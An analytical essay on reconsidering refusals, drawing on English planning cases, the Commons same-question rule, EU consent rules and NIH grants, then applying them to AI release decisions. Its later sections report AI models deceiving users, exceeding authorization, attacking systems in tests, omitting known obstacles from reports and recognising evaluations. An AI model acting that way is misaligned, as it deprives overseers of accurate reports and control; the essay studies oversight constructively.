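The council can decline an application only if it concludes that the development and the land are "the same or substantially the same" as before, and that neither the local plan nor anything else relevant has changed significantly since the earlier refusal. Even then, it may choose to hear the application. *Making an application* describes this discretion as a way to accommodate applicants who have genuinely tried to overcome the earlier objections. If the council declines, it returns the application, and the applicant can normally challenge that only by judicial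 review.

Judicial review is a slow remedy for a two-year bar. The inspector dismissed Harrison's appeal in September 2011, and the court ruled in his favor in May 2013, when the bar had less than four months left. According to the High Court's transcript, his barrister complained that the remedy was not real if a council could "spin the 2 years out". She asked for an order requiring the council to decide the same application if Harrison resubmitted it. The deputy judge had already said he was not inclined to make such an order.

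Scotland also had a two-year period, according to the Scottish Government's *Planning Circular 3/2013* (2013), but has since extended it to five years. The circular's replacement, *Planning circular 3/2022* (2022), suggests comparing the type, scale, design and boundaries of the two developments, and any measures to reduce their harm. To decide whether circumstances have changed, councils should consider why they refused the earlier application, which policies are new, and what other people have built nearby since. The circular's advice on repeat applications doesn't mention the applicant's motive.

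A longer bar on repeat applications gives opponents more rest but also makes a mistaken refusal last longer. The bar can end before the five years are up, because adopting a new local plan will usually count as a significant change.

### A smaller garage and half a housing site

After the judgment in Harrison's case, councils had to decide whether the new application was substantially the same as the old one and whether the applicant was trying to wear down opposition. Later cases show that a council can easily get either question wrong.

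Raymond Gill had permission for a double garage beside his house in Bedfordshire, on protected Green Belt land. The permission expired before he started, and he then built a garage more than twice the approved size. In March 2014 an inspector upheld the council's order to demolish it. The garage and earlier extensions had together increased the footprint of the original house by about 130%, which the inspector considered disproportionate.

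Gill made six applications in the next 14 months. In one, he called the building an "Annexe", and his agent insisted that it was "absolutely nothing whatsoever like the garage". In the last, he offered to cut the garage's footprint from 77 to 54 square meters and lower the roof by 1.65 meters, but the council declined to consider the application.

In *R (Gill) v Central Bedfordshire Council* (2015), the High Court held that the council could reasonably treat the smaller garage as substantially the same. It would stand in the same place, and the total increase in footprint would still be 111%, so the inspector's objection still applied. Mrs Justice Lang thought six applications in 14 months were exactly what section 70A was meant to address. But the council lost and had to consider the matter again, because its letter had also said that it could not accept an application to alter an unlawful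 building. That was wrong in law, and the judge could not tell how much the mistake had influenced the decision.

In the Bridgend case in Wales, Paul Evans applied six times to build houses on a narrow, wooded strip beside a main road. The council refused every time, and in August 2023 an inspector dismissed his third appeal, over a plan for 15 homes. Evans then divided the strip in two and applied to build nine homes on each part. Together, the two applications proposed 18 homes on almost the same land, three more than the council had just refused.

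The council's development manager called the division a ruse and declined both applications. In *Paul Evans v Bridgend County Borough Council* (2024), the High Court held that this was irrational. The council could have approved one application without the other, so it had to compare each of them separately with the refused plan. Nine homes on about half the land were not substantially the same as 15 on all of it. The manager's evidence also did not directly address whether Evans was trying to exert pressure. (Evans, who represented himself, also claimed £28,876.78 in compensation. The judge noticed that this was the exact sum awarded in Harrison's case, where it had been for legal costs, and refused it.)

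The manager had good reason to be suspicious, because Evans's surveys treated the strip as one site and his plans numbered the homes consecutively across both parts. But some of the changes responded to the inspector. She had objected to cars turning in and out of the site, and the new plans let in only pedestrians and cyclists. She had also lacked up-to-date evidence about protected species, and Evans now supplied a bat survey. The council doubted that a car-free development complied with its policies, but that was a reason to refuse the applications after considering them. As the barrister Arevik Jackson explains in *Hopeless but not the same?*, a council can't use section 70A just because it thinks an application will fail.

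The size of the reduction doesn't explain why the two cases came out differently. Gill's garage was 30% smaller than the one he had built, and each of Evans's applications had 40% fewer homes than the refused plan. In Gill, the High Court considered whether the new proposal dealt with the reason for refusal, and a smaller garage that was still too big did not. In Bridgend, the judge mainly compared the number of homes and the area of land. Splitting a plan can therefore get an applicant another hearing despite the bar, although the council could still refuse both applications.

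### An enforcement notice with no expiry date

Councils have had more success with section 70C, which Parliament added in 2011. It applies when a council has issued an enforcement notice, an order to undo something built or done without permission. The council can then decline any later application to permit any part of what the notice prohibits. Section 70C has no time limit, and the council does not have to find that nothing has changed.

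The Court of Appeal considered this power in *R (Moran) v Medway Council* (2026). In 2017 the council had issued a notice against people living in caravans on a plot in Kent. It later cleared the land twice and used section 70C to turn away seven applications. Moran, who became the registered owner in 2020, applied in 2023 to put caravans and mobile homes there for Gypsy and Traveller families. He submitted studies of the landscape and wildlife, and noted that the area needed 34 more pitches by 2035. The council declined to determine the application.

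Moran argued that section 70C was meant to stop people from delaying enforcement, and that there was nothing to delay because the land was already clear. The court held instead that the section's purpose was to stop an occupier from insisting on more than one decision about the planning merits of the same breach. Preventing delay or attrition might be a useful side effect, but the council did not have to show that Moran intended either.

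This makes section 70C much easier to use than section 70A, because officials only compare two documents and don't have to judge anyone's motives. But it can shut out someone who has never had a full hearing. No inspector had ruled on whether people could live on this plot. An occupant had tried to appeal against the 2017 notice, but the Planning Inspectorate found that the occupant had no right of appeal. Council officers did assess the merits before they turned Moran away, but they wrongly placed the site in a high-risk flood zone. The court thought the error made no difference, because the officers had several other reasons. An ordinary planning appeal would have let Moran contest those reasons too.

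An earlier case, which the Court of Appeal described as consistent with its ruling, had limited the use of section 70C. Banghard had permission for a storage building but built a house on the same footprint. After losing his appeal, he applied to turn the house into a storage building. In 2017 the High Court held that the council could not use section 70C, because the notice was against a house and nobody had considered the storage proposal. The judge described the fundamental principle as being that an individual "can have their application determined once".

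These cases don't show how often either power works, because most applicants who are turned away probably never go to court. They suggest that councils find a test of motive hard to apply. A test of overlap is easier, but it is fair only if somebody has already considered the merits properly, or the applicant had a real chance to ask for that.

### The same question in the House of Commons

In the House of Commons, members of Parliament may not vote twice in one session on motions that are the same in substance. The rule dates from 1604. A session usually lasts about a year. The Speaker, who chairs the Commons, decides whether two motions are the same in substance.

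On March 18, 2019, John Bercow became the first Speaker in about a century to enforce the rule. MPs had twice rejected the agreement that Theresa May's government had negotiated for leaving the European Union, and May wanted a third vote. In his *Speaker's Statement* (2019), Bercow ruled that the government could not bring back substantially the same proposition. According to the Gibraltar Chronicle, he explained that the second vote had been legitimate because the government had changed the deal and added three new documents since the first.

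| Vote in 2019 | For | Against | Margin of defeat | What the government had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 15 | 202 | 432 | 230 | |
| March 12 | 242 | 391 | 149 | Added documents about how the deal would work |
| March 29 | 286 | 344 | 58 | Left out the political declaration |

The deal consisted of the withdrawal agreement, a binding treaty on the terms of leaving, and the political declaration, which described the relationship the two sides hoped to have afterwards. On March 25, the Conservative MP Julian Lewis asked why the Speaker would allow another vote on exactly the same deal. May replied that any new motion would meet the Speaker's requirements (Lewis, 2019, *Prime Minister*). The government kept the deal the same but changed the motion, asking MPs to approve the withdrawal agreement without the declaration.

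Bercow accepted this motion as new and substantially different, according to Parallel Parliament's *Speaker's Statement* (2019). He also ruled that the government could not get round the rule simply by inserting words telling the House to disregard it, or by holding a preliminary vote to clear the way for a repeated motion.

The change did have a legal effect, because a 2018 law barred the government from ratifying the treaty until MPs had approved both parts. A yes vote on March 29 would have secured a longer delay from the EU, though the government would still have needed further legislation to ratify the treaty. But the withdrawal agreement was word for word the one MPs had rejected on March 12, and many of them objected to its terms for the Irish border.

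Under the reasoning in Harrison and Gill, an unchanged treaty with the same border terms would look like a repeat. Bercow could not easily have applied that test, because a legislature gives no official reasons for a refusal. The 391 MPs who voted no on March 12 had different objections, and some disliked the political declaration more than the treaty. Bercow could compare only the two motions with any confidence.

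The deal gained 84 votes between January and March without major changes to its main terms. Some MPs may have tired of the dispute, but refusing had also become riskier for supporters of Brexit, who feared a long delay or no Brexit at all. May had also promised to resign if the deal passed. The rule delayed the third vote by a matter of days but did not prevent it.

Bercow used the rule again in October, after Boris Johnson had negotiated a revised deal. On a Saturday, MPs voted to withhold approval until they had passed the legislation to carry it out. The government tried to hold the vote again on Monday. Bercow refused because the House had already decided the matter, according to UK Parliament's *Statement from the Speaker of House of Commons*. He considered the circumstances as well as the wording, and little had changed in two days. On Tuesday the government put the legislation to MPs,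 who backed it in principle by 329 votes to 299. The rule did not apply to this vote because a bill was a different question from a motion.

Critics thought the rule gave one person too much power. The think tank Policy Exchange argued that if a majority wanted the deal, blocking a vote would frustrate the will of the House. It also accused Bercow of allowing opponents of the government to reopen settled questions. According to Parallel Parliament, an MP made a similar complaint on March 18, pointing out that Bercow had allowed votes on two similar attempts to take control of the Commons' agenda. The Bingham Centre, which studies the rule of law, defended the ruling as a way to protect the Commons from the executive. The government controls most of the Commons' timetable, so without some limit it can keep putting the same question to a vote.

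The bar lasted so long largely by accident, because the session that began in June 2017 ran until October 2019, more than twice as long as usual. The government could have escaped the rule by asking the Queen to end the session early. The Australian Senate's rule depends less on the length of the session, because it stops applying six months after the earlier vote even if the session continues, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Motions and questions*. Senators can also lift it by rescinding that vote. In Canada, Speaker Lucien Lamoureux once gave the benefit of the doubt to an MP who wanted a vote, and allowed the motion because it was unclear whether the House had already decided the question, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Selected Decisions of Speaker Lucien Lamoureux 1966*.

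### Asking users for consent

Websites and apps can ask for permission far more often than a developer can apply to build houses. Suppose someone who doesn't want to share personal data has a 5% chance of clicking "accept" each time, through haste or irritation. If the errors are independent, a company that asks every week has a 93% chance of getting a yes within a year.

The EU's Digital Markets Act limits how often the largest platforms can ask again for consent. They need a user's consent to combine personal data from different services. If the user refuses or withdraws consent, the company may not repeat the request for the same purpose more than once within a year. In the example, an original request and one repeat have a combined 10% chance of success.

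This rule is easy to check by counting requests, but the result depends on which requests are treated as having the same purpose. A company that divides "personalization" into personalized advertising, recommendations and search results could claim a separate repeat request for each. The company decides first how to divide purposes, and the European Commission can challenge that decision later. The Act also prohibits companies from evading their duties through the design of their services, so the Commission can act against the more obvious evasions.

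The Digital Services Act covers many more online platforms but is much vaguer. It bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and it lets the Commission issue guidelines on repeatedly asking users for a choice they have already made, especially through intrusive pop-ups. It doesn't limit the number of requests or set a waiting period. The ban also doesn't cover practices that fall under EU data protection or consumer law, so it excludes many requests for consent to use personal data.

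Cookie banners have been the most familiar gap in these rules. EU law requires consent for most cookies that track people, but does not specify how long a website must respect a refusal. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, that sites wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. Users would also be able to refuse with a single click, and eventually to set their choice once in their browser. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of reducing the number of consent requests, though they opposed other parts of the package.

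Asking every six months is a large improvement on asking at every visit, but refusals would still be less durable than approvals. A site that received consent could rely on it for as long as it remained valid, while a person who refused could face ten requests in five years. If that person has a 5% chance of agreeing by mistake each time, they have about a 40% chance of doing so at least once. A browser setting would protect people better, because it would answer the requests for them. It would also keep their refusal when they delete their cookies, which is where sites usually store that record.

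### One resubmission at the NIH

A limit on asking again can also affect how reviewers treat the requests they still receive. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, let scientists resubmit a rejected grant application twice until 2009. As funding tightened, more of the successful applicants needed two or three rounds. An NIH review of its own procedures raised the concern that panels were favoring applications on their last permitted attempt. Strong new applications then had to wait, because reviewers knew the applicants could resubmit.

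From January 2009, the NIH allowed scientists to resubmit a rejected grant application only once. After a second rejection, they had to propose a substantially different project, and rewording the title and aims was not enough. NIH staff had to decide whether an application was really new.

The NIH reported that the change had the intended effects, with more awards going to first-time applications and less time between the first submission and the award. Neither result shows that the NIH was choosing better research, because a limit on attempts can produce figures like these by itself. Suppose a funder makes 30 awards to first submissions, 30 to second submissions and 40 to third ones. If it abolishes the third attempt and changes nothing else, the share of awards going to first submissions rises from 30% to 50%. The average wait also falls, because the slowest awards are no longer made.

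The limit also shut out good projects. When a funder can pay for only a small fraction of applications, it rejects many that its reviewers consider excellent, so a second rejection may reflect the budget more than any fault in the science. New investigators suffered most, because a young scientist with one main line of research can't easily start another. Established scientists had to redirect their laboratories to make their new applications different enough from the rejected ones.

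In April 2014 the NIH relaxed its limit on resubmissions. It still allows only one formal resubmission, but a scientist can then submit the same idea as a new application, and staff no longer check whether it resembles an earlier one. This ended the disputes over similarity, but in practice it also removed the limit on how many times a scientist can submit the same idea.

The 2014 rule can leave reviewers unaware of an earlier refusal, as in IRB shopping. In a formal resubmission, the scientist responds to the earlier criticisms, so reviewers can see what they were. A new application is not allowed to mention the earlier reviews. The NIH could have stopped checking whether new applications were too similar to earlier ones and still asked applicants what they had changed.

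### When a final refusal makes reviewers lenient

The NIH panels appear reluctant to reject last-chance applications, which is a problem for any strict bar on asking again. In the earlier example, reviewers consider 500 good proposals and 500 bad ones. If every refused proposal returns once, unchanged, they approve 480 of the good and 95 of the bad over the two rounds.

Now suppose the body abolishes the second round. If the reviewers keep to their standard, they approve 400 good proposals and 50 bad ones. But they may lower the pass mark if they hesitate to refuse proposals that can't return. If they are still as able to tell good proposals from bad ones, a pass mark that lets them approve 90% of the good proposals also lets through 20% of the bad. They then approve 450 good proposals and 100 bad ones, which is fewer good proposals and more bad ones than if everyone could return once.

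Real reviewers may not become that much more lenient, and repeated reviews are seldom independent. Still, a bar on asking again is safer if it clearly lets a proposer who fixes the problem return, since reviewers can then refuse without feeling that they are ending a project permanently. The US patent office's abandoned limit on continuations had an exception for applicants with a good reason to file another.

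The conditions for asking again also have to depend on the reason for the refusal. Evans got another hearing by dividing a site, and May got one by dividing a motion. Renaming his garage didn't help Gill, because officials looked at the building. A test based on the reason for refusal is harder to evade than one based on names, numbers or wording.

Another approach is to hear the proposal again but make it harder to reverse the refusal without explanation. At Hartlepool Borough Council, if the planning committee is inclined to approve something it previously refused, a councillor should state what has changed significantly before the vote. A change in the committee's membership doesn't count. If inspectors have also refused the plan, the councillor should explain why the committee should no longer follow them. Neighbors still face another hearing, and a determined committee can still find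 something to call a change. But the explanation goes on the record while objectors can still challenge it, and a sound proposal can be reconsidered without a two-year wait.

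## What has happened after AI releases were refused

A Hartlepool councillor who wants to approve a plan that the committee once refused should first state what has changed. The leading AI developers have published no such rule for their models. Their safety frameworks cover approval in detail but contain very little about models that have failed. So when OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, outsiders had to work out what had changed.

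### Who can refuse a release

The table shows who held the power of refusal at three developers under their 2025 frameworks.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | The board | More tests or stronger safeguards, then another recommendation |
| Anthropic | Staff who report on the model's abilities and safeguards | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Nobody named, though the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear of a decision to proceed | Stronger or interim safeguards, then another assessment |
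| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | An "appropriate" governance body | Nobody named | Better safeguards and a revised safety case |

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer is the executive who oversees the company's framework, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders who elect part of its board. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a model's risks are acceptable.

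Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, and OpenAI began rewriting its own in August. Leadership overrides at OpenAI and unclear authority at Google DeepMind were still concerns that summer, judging by the Future of Life Institute's index.

At all three companies, when a model is refused release, its developers improve the safeguards and ask again. This process suits a model with a fixable fault, but the 2025 texts did not require a company to publish its reasons for a refusal, repeat the tests that the model failed, or mention the refusal when it later approved a successor. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive, who makes or shares the decision, also runs the business that loses sales while the release is delayed, whereas Richmond's planning officers had no such stake in houseboats.

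The frameworks deal mainly with dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. Abilities and behavior are connected, since bad behavior does more damage in a model that can also break into computers. OpenAI had made that point a few weeks earlier when it explained a delay to GPT-6 Astra.

### The delay before GPT-6 Astra

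In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised another organization's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the firm that hosts AI models. Although Astra was not involved, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28 under new security requirements.

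On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Roughly, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company therefore had to write part of its standard when it already had a model to judge by it, which makes it easier to fit the standard to the model.

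Still, outsiders could see what OpenAI thought it had fixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test based on the incident, using tasks so hard that a model might attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the runs and Astra in none. According to OpenAI, Astra was also flagged about half as often for the more serious kinds of misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

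The results of an outside test were worse. On September 28 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did, according to Jasper Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026). The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the result is hard to interpret. Robert Kirk, who leads this testing at the institute, still found it concerning because the model also attacked targets that it had described as real.

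OpenAI and the institute measured different things, and both results may be right. But OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra as the baseline for later models, so any doubt about it carries over to them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On the day the institute published its report, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had done worse than its predecessor in tests of both behaviors, Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026).

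OpenAI's refusal was commercially costly. It came the day before the company's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson gave the company credit for refusing but thought no private company should make such decisions alone. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its own unreleased models, and competitors might treat its delay as an opportunity. He expected skeptics to call the announcement an advertisement for the model's power, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

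OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model (the product of the first stage of training) while it worked on the faults. It was open about planning to ask again and about needing to fix the faults first.

Another model with the same version number appeared within a month. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26, covers GPT-6.1 Terra. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests.) In the earlier GPT-5.6 family, Terra was the cheaper model below the flagship. If OpenAI derived GPT-6.1 Terra from the refused model, this was a kind of narrowing, but a shared version number doesn't establish that. The Robodebt files had the same problem, and officials could argue about whether an old objection applied because nobody had recorded exactly what the objection was to.

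OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. In the highlights of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. The results were most similar in tests of agentic work, where the model carries out long tasks by itself. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also found it harder to monitor in some tests and more likely to notice that it was being tested.

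All of these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra. None of the highlights mentions GPT-6.1.

| Model | Compared with | What got worse | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Keeping to what the user intended | Release, at first to a small group |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Its predecessor | Keeping to its authorization, and reporting its actions honestly | Refusal |
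| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Reporting obstacles it knew about | Release |

So a model can do worse than its predecessor on one of these measures and still pass. OpenAI described the absolute rates for GPT-5.6 as low, which suggests that the size of the problem matters more than whether it grew. That is sensible, but outsiders can't judge a result this way without the numbers, and the public accounts of GPT-6.1's failure don't include any.

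### Repair or a lower bar

OpenAI may have fixed GPT-6.1's tendency to exceed its authorization in GPT-6.2. GPT-6.1 did worse on this than its predecessor, while GPT-6.2 roughly matched GPT-6 Astra on most tests of agentic work. If those tests include the one that GPT-6.1 failed, OpenAI fixed the fault or at least reduced it to the earlier level. Seven weeks may have been enough, since the company planned to keep the base model and would have had to redo only the later training.

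OpenAI also put the unfavorable information about omitted obstacles near the front of the card, which suggests that it was not trying to hide it. As reasons for the release, it cited safeguards that it called its strongest yet and tighter internal security against misuse and unauthorized behavior by the models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the release, lists alignment training, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's protections.

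The case for a lowered bar rests mainly on the other reason OpenAI refused GPT-6.1, which was that the model misreported what it had done. GPT-6.2 has a similar fault, since it reports obstacles less reliably than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz, who already considered GPT-6 Astra badly misaligned, also argued that tests become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them, and that a similar score from a newer model therefore means OpenAI is losing ground.

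Whether OpenAI repaired most of the fault depends on how much worse GPT-6.1 was. Suppose GPT-6 Astra leaves out a known obstacle in 5% of its reports and GPT-6.2 does so in 8%. If GPT-6.1 did so in 25%, OpenAI repaired most of the fault. If GPT-6.1 did so in 9%, the model hardly improved, and either the standard changed or the other ground decided the matter. Either figure for GPT-6.1 is consistent with what OpenAI has published.

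The tests also changed over the same weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, lists two tests of deception towards users, "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". By October 7, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) had added a test called "Blocker Deception", which the GPT-6.2 card also includes. Programmers call an obstacle that stops their work a blocker, so this test probably produced the finding about omitted obstacles.

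OpenAI may have added the test because of what it saw in GPT-6.1, which would be good practice, or it may only have renamed an old test. Either way, the headings don't show whether GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 faced the same test with the same pass mark.

The repeated-review formula can also apply when an AI developer asks for approval only once. A company can train many versions of one base model and test them all before proposing one for release. Testing ten faulty versions is much like reviewing one faulty proposal ten times, although versions with the same base probably share many faults, which lowers the risk. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose GPT-6.2 this way, but a passing score is more informative if the developer also reports how many versions it tried.

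On balance, the record fits a partial repair better than a reviewer worn down by repeated requests. OpenAI seems to have dealt with the authorization problem and accepted some loss of honesty in reporting, perhaps because it trusted its other safeguards to make up for it. This is a guess, but OpenAI could check it fairly easily by running GPT-6.1 through the November tests and adding the results to the card as a new column.

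### An objection answered before release

One dispute over GPT-6.2 Astra is much better documented, because an outside tester measured the fault before and after OpenAI fixed it. SecureBio, an organization that studies biological risks, got access to the model on October 26, four weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. It delivered preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions of the model on November 6, and submitted its final report on November 13, four days before the release.

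SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help users get around the safety checks on orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests and also runs separate software, called classifiers, that blocks dangerous exchanges. GPT-6.2 Astra gave no help at any stage when the classifiers were on, but an early version tested without them refused only 2.1% of the requests. Previous pre-release models had refused all of them.

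SecureBio objected to how the model behaved with its classifiers off, even though OpenAI could have replied that the public would only use the protected version. It reasoned that someone may find a way past the classifiers and that OpenAI may switch them off for customers it trusts. After the preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused 100% of the requests with the classifiers off.

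Outsiders should be able to see what they saw here when a proposal has been repaired: there was a specific objection, and the same reviewer ran the same test on both versions. The evidence is still weaker than it looks, because OpenAI knew which test the model had failed and could have trained the new version on similar requests. A new test of the same behavior would have been better evidence that the improvement extended beyond the benchmark.

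SecureBio had no power to refuse the release. It could have complained in public if OpenAI had kept the early version, but its report came out on December 2, fifteen days after people started using the model.

### Changing the standard

A developer can also turn a refusal into an approval by rewriting the framework the model has to satisfy. It then doesn't have to ask for a second review of any particular model, and the public sees a revised policy instead of a reversed decision.

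OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly and stay more protective than the rival. The company reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to everyone and reduce how much harm OpenAI's own safeguards could prevent.

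Critics saw the start of a race to the bottom. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and those of an equally capable rival stop 80%. The condition about staying ahead of the rival would let OpenAI drop to 81%, raising the share of dangerous requests that succeed from 1% to 19%. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent that, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the same revision also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models (models with extra training for a particular purpose), and that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes.

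There is no sign that OpenAI used the clause for GPT-6.2, since the highlights of the card contain no such announcement. But the company refused GPT-6.1 and approved GPT-6.2 after it had begun rewriting the whole framework in August 2026. It was still using the labels "High" and "Critical" in November, but the requirements behind them may have changed, so an outsider who wants to compare the two decisions needs to know which text applied to each.

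Anthropic has revised its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, several times. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter level of protection, it narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft of the model by sophisticated insiders, including some employees with access to the systems that run it. Anthropic described the change as clarifying which attackers the level was meant to stop. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought the change might be small but objected to the company weakening its standard at the last minute in order to meet it.

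The revision of February 2026 went much further. Anthropic had promised not to train more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved much of the old promise into the second category. In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing regular risk reports and safety goals against which it would grade itself.

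Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped on its own while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if only careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the reasoning understandable but took it as a sign that safety methods were falling behind. He also worried that without a fixed limit, danger could build up gradually with no single moment causing alarm, which he called "frog-boiling". Slicing works the same way on a committee that judges each step against the previous one.

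Both companies' arguments from competition have the same structure, which can be seen in the break-even formula from Henry and Ottaviani's model. If a rival's model would cause most of the harm anyway, approving one's own model adds less loss, and the 80% threshold in the earlier example falls to 50% once that loss is no bigger than the gain. This reasoning can be sound for one company. But if five companies each treat the other four's releases as inevitable, all five lower their thresholds, and the harm each assumed would happen anyway results partly from the others reasoning the same way.

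In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The list was a standing refusal of whole classes of projects, and employees could cite it against any new proposal. In February 2025, Google removed the list and promised instead to use human oversight and to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

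Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, cited global competition for AI leadership as the reason for the new principles. They thought democracies should lead and should work with companies to support national security. Human Rights Watch criticized Google for abandoning its own red lines. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, said removing the pledge erased the work of the people who had fought for it. A country's need for defense may well be a good reason to reconsider a ban on weapons work. But a ban is easier to apply to a new project than a requirement for "appropriate" oversight, which people can dispute each time, so those who won in 2018 would have to win again for each project.

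### A release in stages at the government's request

The US government has intervened in a release without refusing it. In June 2026 OpenAI showed officials its plans for the GPT-5.6 models and what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the government asked for a limited preview before any broader release. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened the models to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government.

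This looks like narrowing, except that the reviewer proposed it. OpenAI planned to use the preview for further testing and for coordination with the partners. It had already used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for ways around its safeguards, but a few weeks with selected users could plausibly reveal problems that this search had missed.

OpenAI had released a model in stages before, in 2019. That February it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program for generating text, because it feared misuse. Over the next nine months it released increasingly large versions, and then the full one after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The danger turned out much smaller than the company had feared, so the initial refusal was arguably a mistake, and releasing the model in stages was a reasonable way to find that out.

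On the first day of the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI announced that it planned to make the models generally available in the coming weeks, and it promised an updated system card with that release. It later published the fuller card and kept the models' June risk ratings of High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry.

The request therefore delayed the wider release but did not prevent it. A delay may be all the government wanted, and partners who defend computer networks had some time to prepare. But officials had no power to block the release, so if the preview had revealed something alarming, they would have had to persuade OpenAI to abandon a plan it had already announced.

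## Reconsideration rules for AI deployment reviews

OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to tell how far GPT-6.2 Astra fixed the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. Clear rules on reconsideration would have made that easy to check. The table suggests ten such rules, adapted from planning, medicine and other fields where people ask again after a refusal. Nobody appears to have tried them together.

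| Rule | What it counters | Closest model elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A written refusal states its grounds and what would cure them | Disputes over what the reviewers objected to | English refusal notices |
| 2. Every later reviewer sees a register of refusals | Shopping for a reviewer | The disclosure duty the FDA considered in 2002 |
| 3. Someone other than the proposer decides whether anything material has changed | Asking until reviewers tire | Section 70A in English planning |
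| 4. Renamed, retrained or reduced versions count as the same proposal while the ground of refusal applies | Reframing and narrowing | The ruling on Gill's smaller garage |
| 5. Reviewers count each pilot together with earlier ones | Slicing | Green Belt decisions that count all earlier extensions to a house |
| 6. Each return needs stronger evidence from new tests | Lucky passes and training to the test | Error budgets in drug trials |
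| 7. Executives may stop an approved release but not approve a refused one | Overrides | 45 CFR 46.112 |
| 8. An independent person sets the agenda for the second hearing | One-sided hearings | FDA meetings where agency staff present their doubts |
| 9. A refused system gains nothing from a later change of standard without a separate justification | Lowering the bar to fit a model | Approval standards fixed before research starts |
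| 10. Approvals expire | One yes outlasting several noes | Yearly review of riskier medical studies |

### Recording the refusal

Suppose a company wants to release Harbor, an AI agent that handles email, invoices and files for businesses. The company's review panel gives Harbor 149 long tasks that create opportunities for it to exceed its instructions, for example by paying an invoice when the user asked only for a summary. Harbor exceeds its instructions in nine tasks, or 6%. The company's limit is 2%, so the panel refuses to approve the release.

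As the Robodebt case suggests, the written refusal should describe what the system does rather than rely on its name: "In 9 of 149 tests on long tasks with access to email and payments, this agent took actions its user had not authorized." The panel should also identify the version it tested, the standard it applied, and what would change its mind, such as a clean result on new tasks of the same kind. It should give all its grounds at once. Otherwise a company could fix one fault, then learn of another the panel already knew about.

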